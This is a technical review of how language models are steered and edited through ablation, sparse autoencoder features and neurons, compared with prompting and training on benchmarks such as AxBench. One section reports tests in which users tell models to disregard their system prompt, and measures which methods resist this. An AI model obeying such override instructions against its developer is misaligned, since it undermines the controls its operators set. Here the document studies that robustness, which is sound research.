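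The choice of ablation method also changes the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matched sentence containing different names. This disturbs the model less, but requires designing matched sentences for each task. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, so someone who used zero ablation to choose which components to edit would often choose different ones than with counterfactual ablation.

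The optimal constant has a drawback for control, because Li and Janson choose it to preserve the model's existing predictions on one set of inputs. Someone who ablates a component to change the output may want those predictions to change. A low importance score also doesn't prove that a component does nothing, because later components can compensate for its removal. Still, the result means that bad text after zeroing a head is weak evidence about what the head does.

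### Learned features as components

An attention head or a layer takes part in many computations, so switching it off rarely removes just one concept. Sparse autoencoders offer smaller parts. In the usual form, the autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalizing the use of many features at once, so most entries of f are zero on any given token. Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active, or by asking a language model to summarize those texts.

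To clamp feature i at a value c, they change the activation to

x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting a sparse feature's activation to a large value c forces the feature to be present, and setting it to zero removes it. This is steering with a strength that depends on the input, because the edit changes nothing when the feature is already at c. Zero is also a more sensible replacement for a sparse feature than for an attention head's output, because later layers regularly receive inputs in which the feature is zero.

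Removing a feature can leave some of the activation along that feature's direction, while directional ablation removes all of it. For example, the activation (3, 1) from earlier measures 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the autoencoder gives this feature a strength of 2 and the remaining 0.6 comes from other features that overlap with it, removing the feature leaves (1.8, −0.6), which still measures 0.6 along the direction.

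The best-known demonstration dates from 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of Claude. According to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic had set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level. According to liamobuilds, in the personal blog *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, the change shifted the model's whole view of the world, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The demonstration was vivid evidence that a learned feature can control what a large model writes about, but the control was coarse, since the model couldn't stop talking about the bridge.

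Autoencoders also lose information. The clamping formula above keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, but many experiments replace x with the edited x̂ and discard the rest. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

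Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability hadn't realized this, perhaps because almost all papers reported the loss on a linear scale, where a serious rise can look small. In a reply, the user leogao added that scores with zero ablation as their baseline are misleadingly high. Suppose a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder inserted, and 12 with the layer's activations set to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" 95% of the gap between 12 and 2, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is serious.

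Choosing the right feature also takes care, because a feature's label may not predict what editing it will do. In May 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike from their usual descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its strength by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they might stand for blue, but one of them turned out to respond to much more than blue.

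### Separate parts for a country and a question

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of concepts as separable parts. Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries, and it got all of them right. To answer, the model must combine a country with a relation, such as "capital of". They wanted to know whether each country and each relation had its own group of features.

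They began with prompts that give the capitals of three countries and then ask for a fourth, such as China's. At each layer, they used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to describe the activations. They kept the five strongest features at each token and linked two features in neighboring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, since these are usually too general to belong to one country. The remaining features formed linked groups, each running through several layers.

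Deng and colleagues tested how much a group mattered by setting all its features to zero and measuring the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Two or three groups typically had far more effect than the rest. The main group for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency. They defined a country's group as the features common to all three relations, and a relation's group as the features common to all ten countries.

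None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain, so the labels would not have been enough to identify those groups. For the country task, the researchers identified each group by ablating it and looking at the model's new answers.

| Question | Edit | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | None | Beijing 97% |
| Capital of China | Remove China | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
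| Capital of China | Remove "capital" | the 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
| Language of China | Replace China with Nigeria | English 71%, Yoruba 5.6% |
| Language of China | Replace "language" with "capital" | Beijing 96% |
| Language of China | Replace "language" with "currency" | Yuan 12%, Ren 8.4% |

After the components for China are removed, the model still names a capital, but of some other country, while removing those for the capital-of relation shifts its output toward words connected with China. This is what one would expect if separate components handled the country and the relation.

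To replace one group of features with another, Deng and colleagues zeroed the first group and raised each feature in the second by a proportion of the highest strength they had recorded for it. They tested these swaps on differently worded questions with no examples in the prompt, and counted a swap as successful if the model gave the answer that fitted the new group. They also replaced the country and the attribute being asked about at the same time. If the prompt asks for the capital of China, replacing China with Nigeria and "capital" with "language" makes the answer "English".

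| What the edit replaces | Capital | Currency | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| The relation | 100% | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| Both | 100% | 77% | 93% | 90% |

Each column gives the relation that the new answer should express. If country swaps and relation swaps failed independently, making both together would succeed about 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of the time. The actual figure is 90%, so the two edits hardly seem to interfere with each other.

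The edits combined less well for translation. In tests with eleven English words and three target languages, replacing the word worked 75% of the time, replacing the language 98%, and replacing both 64%. Multiplying the first two rates predicts about 74%, so the edits do seem to interfere with each other here. The method mostly failed for verbs. When Deng and colleagues replaced the relation, the model switched to giving the verb's first letter 81% of the time, but never to giving a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Both the translation and verb tasks had already needed a looser procedure, in which several groups together represented each word or relation. The parts may be separable only for simple facts, not for language in general.

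Another doubt is that most country features appear from the first layer, before the model has processed the text much, so swapping them may do little more than changing the word "China" in the prompt to "Nigeria" would. The relation groups are harder to explain this way, because they concentrate in later layers. Deng and colleagues also ran the model on the autoencoders' reconstructions, which have the loss of information that worried Bushnaq, but the model can evidently still answer questions this simple.

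### The return to individual neurons

Autoencoder features are parts of a second network trained to imitate the language model. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this second network was unnecessary. The boldest statement of this argument is Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues against the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they lack the space to represent them separately, which Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish.

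Cammarata now thinks that most neurons that appear to have several functions started with one and developed the others from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The combination looks arbitrary to someone who sees the neuron only at the end of training.

To follow the numbers in this debate, one needs to know that neurons in many current models are gated. Such a neuron computes

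n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds nw to the residual stream, where g and u are its two sets of input weights and w is its output vector. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative, so g acts as a gate. The other factor can have either sign, so the neuron sometimes adds w and sometimes subtracts it. Cammarata counts these two poles separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation still counts, and Cammarata warns against giving a single score much weight. Even so, the contrast with a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI is enormous. By its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

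Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP block in this model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

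The set of weak neurons changes from token to token, so this result doesn't mean that one could delete 92% of the neurons. One would also expect the smallest activations to matter least. Their tests of neuron descriptions are more relevant to control. A second model read a short description of a neuron and estimated how strongly it would fire on each token. Where the neuron fires strongly, putting these estimates in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair. A model given the description could also write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Someone looking for a neuron to edit could therefore search the descriptions and have some idea in advance of when an edit would take effect.

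The sparsity figure came from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared within three weeks. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. In every dense family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

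| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. According to the reply, Goodfire also left one part of each block untouched, a shared expert that runs on every token. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the number it needs to 12%.

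Some of the apparent order may also come from the router. In two other MoE models, expert neurons looked very selective because their strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. But when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

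The reply weakens the claim that models become simpler to read as they grow. No one can inspect 286,000 neurons by hand for each token. That many are needed to preserve everything the model predicts, but an edit to one concept may need far fewer, such as the 128 that Astra changed.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for control by editing them in open models, as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. They describe a neuron as a steering vector w whose strength n depends on the context, because the neuron adds nw to the residual stream. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons therefore has hundreds of thousands of candidate steering vectors, which are available without writing contrasting examples or training anything.

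The difficulty is choosing which neurons to use. For each neuron, Shone and Dunlap used the passages that activate it most, an automated description, and a tool called the J-lens for interpreting what the neuron's output vector contributes to the text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons. The chosen neurons steered "about as well as trained methods". They were less effective at detecting harmful text, where they beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. The steering result still supports editing components, because vectors already in the model roughly matched vectors that researchers had optimized for steering.

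Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), explains why a neuron's output may be a better guide to its role than its inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the software John the Ripper and on prompts about John the Evangelist. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. An edit can still affect more than one subject, since turning this neuron down to suppress the evangelist would affect the software too.

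The *Neuron Persona Library* shows what happens when someone tries every neuron. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The edit to the residual stream h at the neuron's layer was

h ± αr · w/‖w‖

where r is the typical length of the stream at that layer. They started with α = 1.25 and reduced it in steps to as little as 0.5 if the reply was incoherent.

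At first, the push was longer than the residual stream vector it was added to. It was also applied whether or not the neuron would have fired, so the experiment used the neuron's direction but gave up the context-dependence that makes neurons attractive. Measuring how much the neurons contributed would require a comparison with pushes of the same length in random directions. The results come from a single question, and another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labeled the replies without any human check. They are still useful as a catalog of candidate vectors, since anyone can look up a persona and find neurons that produce it.

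Supporters of component editing disagree about which components to edit. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) requires a basic unit to account accurately for the model's activations and to stay clear when the text changes. It concludes that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both conditions, and proposes its own units. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) doubts the underlying idea that some vectors are more natural than others, and sees no reason to treat vectors from sparse autoencoders as more natural than vectors trained directly for the task.

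## The case for prompting and training instead

Someone who only wants to control a model needs to know whether an edit works better than the alternatives, not whether its vector is natural. The simplest alternative is a prompt. An instruction such as "Mention baseball in every answer" requires no access to activations, no contrasting examples, and no search for the right layer and strength. If prompting fails, a developer can train the model on examples of the answers they want. Sceptics argue that an internal edit is worth the trouble only if it beats both prompting and training, and that it often doesn't.

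The first steering experiments were a poor test of whether steering works better than prompting. They used GPT-2 XL, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so putting the word "weddings" in front of a sentence was a much weaker baseline than a clear request to a modern assistant.

### AxBench

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, compares prompting, training and internal edits on the same task. The model has to carry out an instruction, such as writing a poem, while working an unrelated concept into its answer. The benchmark uses the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts are descriptions of randomly sampled sparse autoencoder features, 500 from each of two layers in each model. A typical one is "terms related to apple trees". Each concept comes with 72 example answers that contain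 it and 72 that don't.

Every concept is tried on ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the test. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2: c for the presence of the concept, i for following the instruction, and f for fluency. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero.

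An example shows why this matters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature for hair while Gemma 2 continued the words "She saw a". At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. Suppose the instruction had been to describe a stranger, and the judge gave these scores:

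| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, no mention of hair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate steering, hair mentioned awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong steering, "hair" repeated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The strongest concept effect scores no better than the unmodified model. A method's final score is an average over many answers, so 0.5 could mean that a third of the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

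In the results below, LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights. ReFT-r1 trains a single steering vector, and LoReFT trains a somewhat more flexible edit and applies it to the prompt's activations.

| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
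| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so its scores vary only with the model and the list of concepts. On the fourth list, from layer 10 of the smaller model, LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting, 0.701 to 0.698. Ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model scored 0.714 on the layer 20 list.

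The difference in means, which produced most of steering's early successes, scores less than a third as high as prompting in every column. Autoencoder features score even lower, even though the concepts were descriptions of those features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because Gemma's developers trained it specifically to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the prompts, so the baseline was carefully worded. These objections are reasonable if the aim is to learn what a feature represents, but they matter little if the aim is control, because users benefit from that training without having to do it themselves.

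Prompting also outperforms steering because it changes some tokens' activations more than others, while a steering vector of fixed strength changes them all equally. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without the steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all.

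### Better-trained vectors

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) soon showed that much of the gap came from how people made the vectors. Wu and colleagues trained a vector so that adding it favors the answer with the concept and removing its direction favors the answer without it. On the list from layer 20 of the 9B model, this vector scored 0.892, nearly three times the score for the difference in means. It still beat prompting on only one of the four original lists, the one from layer 10 of the smaller model. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.547 and the trained vector scored 1.269.

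The same experiments weaken the case for training the model. On Gemma 3 27B, LoRA scored 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436 with the same training objective, both well below the single vector. The training set was small, with 72 pairs of answers per concept, and Wu and colleagues think a more thorough search over settings might have helped both methods. Still, on this benchmark, steering beat both training methods but had trouble beating prompting.

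In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and learn the steering strength together with the direction. Their method scored higher than prompting on the 2B model (0.803 vs. 0.698) and on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 vs. 1.060 over 100 concepts), but lower on the 9B model (0.905 vs. 1.075).

They also tested the steered models on school mathematics problems from a short version of GSM8K, where the results on Qwen are no longer nearly tied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

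| Steering method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector at four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Trained vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Making a model bring an irrelevant concept into a calculation lowers its accuracy somewhat, whether by prompting or steering. On Qwen, the prompt lowered accuracy by 4 points, and adding the steering vector at four tokens lowered it by 18. Adding the vector at every token left the model almost unable to do the problems. AxBench uses everyday instructions, so it would not show these losses.

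The highest scores on the layer 20 lists come from Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained an edit to imitate a prompt. At every layer, it changes the activation h to

h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

where z is the steering vector and the learned values w and b determine how hard to push at each token. Training brings the model's activations close to those that a successful prompt would have produced. Here are the main results on the list from layer 20 of the 9B model:

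| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers, strength varies by token | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers, fixed strength | 1.053 |
| Four-token vector (Bao and colleagues) | 0.905 |
| Imitation of a prompt, one layer, strength varies by token | 0.900 |
| Trained vector, one layer (Wu and colleagues) | 0.892 |

So an internal edit can outscore prompting on the sceptics' own benchmark. Most of the improvement over single-layer vectors comes from acting at every layer, which scores 1.053 even with a fixed strength. HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a second network generates the edit, had already reached 1.091. On the 2B model, the imitation scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting, though its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

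Even so, this result is weak evidence against prompting, because the edit is trained to reproduce a prompt's effect, so someone must first find a prompt that works. The edit's lead over prompting is also only 4% on the 9B model, compared with 19% on the 2B model.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues attribute the poor performance of autoencoder features to how people choose them, which is by the text that activates them rather than by their effect on the model's output. They therefore amplify each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words most closely aligned with its direction become more likely. Features that pass this test are more common in later layers, and few of them are activated by those words in the input.

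Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model by keeping only the features with the largest effects, compared with AxBench's 0.191. But they had already scored 0.293 before filtering. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment raised the score from AxBench's 0.140 to 0.387, and filtering raised it to 0.470, so three quarters of the improvement at that layer came from the rerun. Filtering also drops the concepts attached to weak features, while the other methods' scores cover the full list of concepts.

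*From Input to Output* (2026) reports no gain from the same filter on the 2B model under AxBench's own protocol. The two experiments used different instructions, judges and model sizes, so this doesn't refute the 9B result. Small differences between scores from separate papers therefore deserve little trust.

Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled the features instead. They took posts that users of Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. On several forums, the relabeled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. The method keeps at most the 50 best matches per forum, so it suits a researcher asking whether features can steer at all better than a user who has one particular concept in mind. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production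 than in research.

They also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some answers that plainly contained the concept. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench for a different reason, that its concepts are often very narrow and aren't organized by domain or generality. It proposes a benchmark that tests control at several levels of detail.

### Adding a vector to a prompt

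Users can combine the two methods, and the combination works well. Heyman and Vandeputte tested it on formatting instructions from IFEval, using an edit that acts at one layer with a strength that varies by token. Accuracy is the percentage of instructions followed, and a language model scored coherence out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy, edit alone | Accuracy, prompt alone | Accuracy, both | Coherence, prompt alone | Coherence, both |
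|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Adding the edit raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points and lowered coherence by up to 6 points. Five of the twelve kinds of instruction contain a detail that a single vector can't encode, such as the number of sections an answer should have. Presumably the prompt supplies that detail and the edit makes the model more likely to follow it. With those five kinds excluded, an edit at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models.

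### Cost and contrary instructions

Applying a vector takes almost no compute. It requires one addition per coordinate, a few thousand in a model that does billions of operations for each token, and it uses no space in the context. A model has to process a prompt once and then attend to it at every later token. This also takes little compute for a one-sentence instruction, so the saving matters mainly when a vector replaces a long prompt. A trained vector also needs examples and a training run first, whereas a prompt needs only a sentence.

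The better-supported advantage is resistance to users who contradict the developer. Wu and colleagues first tested whether models could avoid a concept that the user's request invites, and prompting worked best on every model. They then took 20 simple rules, such as one about including a telephone number, and had users tell the model to disregard its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Higher scores mean the model still suppressed the behavior while answering well.

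| Model | System prompt | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt works less well on larger models, probably because they follow instructions better, including the user's contrary ones. For the Gemma 2 models, the table shows the vector's results at the better of two layers. At the other layer, the vector did worse than the prompt.

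Bao and colleagues also found that prompting was the easiest method to override. The vectors that best resisted being overridden in their tests were those applied at every token, but this kind also ruined the models' arithmetic. Lowering the strength did not remove the trade-off.

### Building control in during pretraining

Training can also begin much earlier. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built a model with a separate input for control and trained it that way from the start. They begin with what an ordinary model has to infer. Suppose its training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit, and let f be the source. Then

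p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

Suppose "lol" has a probability of 5% if the source is Reddit and 0.1% if it is Wikipedia. If the text so far makes Reddit 90% likely and Wikipedia 10% likely, the model gives "lol" a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 4.5%. Whoever writes the text can change those odds. If the model instead receives "Wikipedia" through a separate input, the probability of "lol" stays at 0.1%, whichever source the text resembles.

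Castillo and colleagues replace the two sources with 844 concepts, made by grouping autoencoder features from Gemma 3 4B. For each stretch of training text, the model gets a list of some concepts that occur in it and some that don't. One network processes the list, and a second network, which generates the text, can access the first but can't change it. The researchers also splice documents together so that the preceding text is a poor guide to what comes next and the model has to rely on the list. During generation, the model predicts a list for each new stretch, and a user steers by changing that list with examples or a one-sentence description.

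The result, Mancelle-3B, steers about as strongly as prompting does on Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, though its answers are worse overall. For each of 50 concepts, Castillo and colleagues then ran an automated search for extra text that would remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent.

| Model and steering method | Share of concept score kept |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, list altered using examples | 92% |
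| Mancelle-3B, list altered using a description | 88% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of concepts | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 19% |

The third row suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can provide much of the protection. The fine-tuned Pythia also steered more strongly than Mancelle before the pushback. However, an opponent trained by reinforcement learning defeated 21 of the fine-tuned Pythia's 47 steered concepts, compared with only 2 of Mancelle's 37. Steering vectors had barely steered Pythia to begin with, which is mostly why they seemed to resist this opponent.

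Mancelle differs from these models in more than its control input, so the fairest comparison is between two smaller models. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of almost the same size on the same data. After the various attacks through the input, the Mancelle version's concept scores stayed between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model's never exceeded 0.83.

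The protection covers only the input. Adding an opposing vector to the residual stream weakens Mancelle's steering about as much as it weakens steering by the later methods. The model also answers 35% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57% for Qwen2.5-3B, which had over 20 times as much training text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating their data nearly ten times. They repeated it partly to reduce labeling, which would otherwise have taken about half as much computation as pretraining.

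## Does one direction represent a concept on every input?

A fixed steering vector is reliable only if a direction that makes one text more cheerful also makes other texts more cheerful. Average scores such as AxBench's can't show whether this is true. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested the effect of steering on individual inputs in two older chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Much of the later research is aimed at explaining their results.

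### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most from a collection of questions that a language model wrote. Each dataset covers one behavior or trait, such as conscientiousness or an interest in science. A typical question quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with "Yes" and "No" listed under the letters A and B. They computed a difference in means from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%.

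They then fitted the slope of the logit difference against steering strength for each question separately. A question with a negative slope is an anti-steerable input, meaning that steering toward the behavior makes the model less likely to show it. Here are four invented questions.

| Question | Letter of the intended answer | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | +3 |
| 2 | B | +2 |
| 3 | A | −1 |
| 4 | A | −1 |

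The vector moved half of the questions the wrong way, but the average slope is +0.75, so reporting only the average would make the vector look successful.

Tan and colleagues found anti-steerable inputs for every behavior they tested, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes for the most steerable behaviors varied widely around a single peak, while those for less steerable behaviors often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. The slopes for preferring immediate rewards formed two clusters, even though Panickssery and colleagues had reported a clear average effect for that behavior.

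A vector with no connection to the behavior would also move about half of the questions the wrong way, so a share near 50% means the vector barely steers the behavior. An anti-steerable input doesn't always produce a wrong answer, though. If steering lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, the model still gives the intended answer a higher probability than the alternative.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the answer format. In the invented example, the vector works when the intended answer is B and backfires when it is A, and the letter accounts for 96% of the variance in the slopes. In the real data, the letter or the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large share of the variance on some datasets and little on others. The favored letter differed across behaviors.

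This happened even though each letter stood for the behavior equally often in the training examples. It also differs from a model's usual bias toward one letter, which shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every steering strength. Because that bias doesn't change the slope, correcting for it doesn't help.

Some behaviors hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets and found that the same layer was best for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer wasn't the cause. They suggest that the data may have been too poor, that the model may not represent these behaviors linearly, or that it may represent what people call one behavior as several.

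### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors under different prompts. They either replaced the standard system prompt with a sentence such as "You are very interested in music" or put that sentence before the user's question. They did the same with a sentence that said the opposite. In the hardest cases, the system prompt used to build the vector encouraged the behavior and the user's message in the test discouraged it, or the reverse.

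Behaviors that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompt, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the gap in behavior and the relative score). This tendency is a problem when the goal is to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

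These tests address the linear representation hypothesis more directly than the original ones, because the hypothesis says that the same direction works on every input. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so success on inputs like those the vector came from is evidence only of local linearity, as Tan and colleagues point out. The results are mixed, since most vectors still work when the prompt changes, but with a smaller effect.

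Behaviors that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability therefore seems to depend mainly on the behavior and the examples used to represent it, and less on the model.

### Forecasting success from the training examples

It may be possible to predict from the examples whether a vector will work. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the behaviors. At a strength of 1, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions. The share ranged from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst.

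They found two predictors, and one is agreement among the training pairs. Let Δᵢ be the activation with the behavior minus the activation without it for pair i, and let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The agreement is the average cosine between them:

agreement = (1/N) Σ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

The agreement equals 1 if all the differences point the same way. The two restaurants from the earlier example had differences of (3, 3) and (3, 5), which average to (3, 4) and have an agreement of 0.99. If the differences had instead been (1, 4) and (1, −4), their average would be (1, 0) and the agreement would be only 0.24. The average would be about a quarter as long as either difference, because the second coordinates cancel.

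Braun measured this cancellation in the thesis that extends the paper. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behavior had the same length, the agreement would be 1 divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least. So even when steering works well, the vector only roughly summarizes how the two activations in any one pair differ.

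The other predictor is how well the vector separates activations with the behavior from those without it. Braun and colleagues measure how far each activation lies along the vector and compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. The cheerful reviews measured 6.2 and 6.6 and the flat ones 2.0 and 0.8, which gives a d′ of about 11. If they had measured 10.4 and 2.4, and 5.4 and −2.6, the averages would be the same but d′ would be only 1.25. One of the flat reviews would already lie further along the vector than one of the cheerful ones, so position on this line would say little about how cheerful a review is.

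Higher values of both measures were associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A shortage of examples can't be the main reason for low agreement, because Braun used 250 pairs, and about 150 were enough to give a stable vector for most behaviors.

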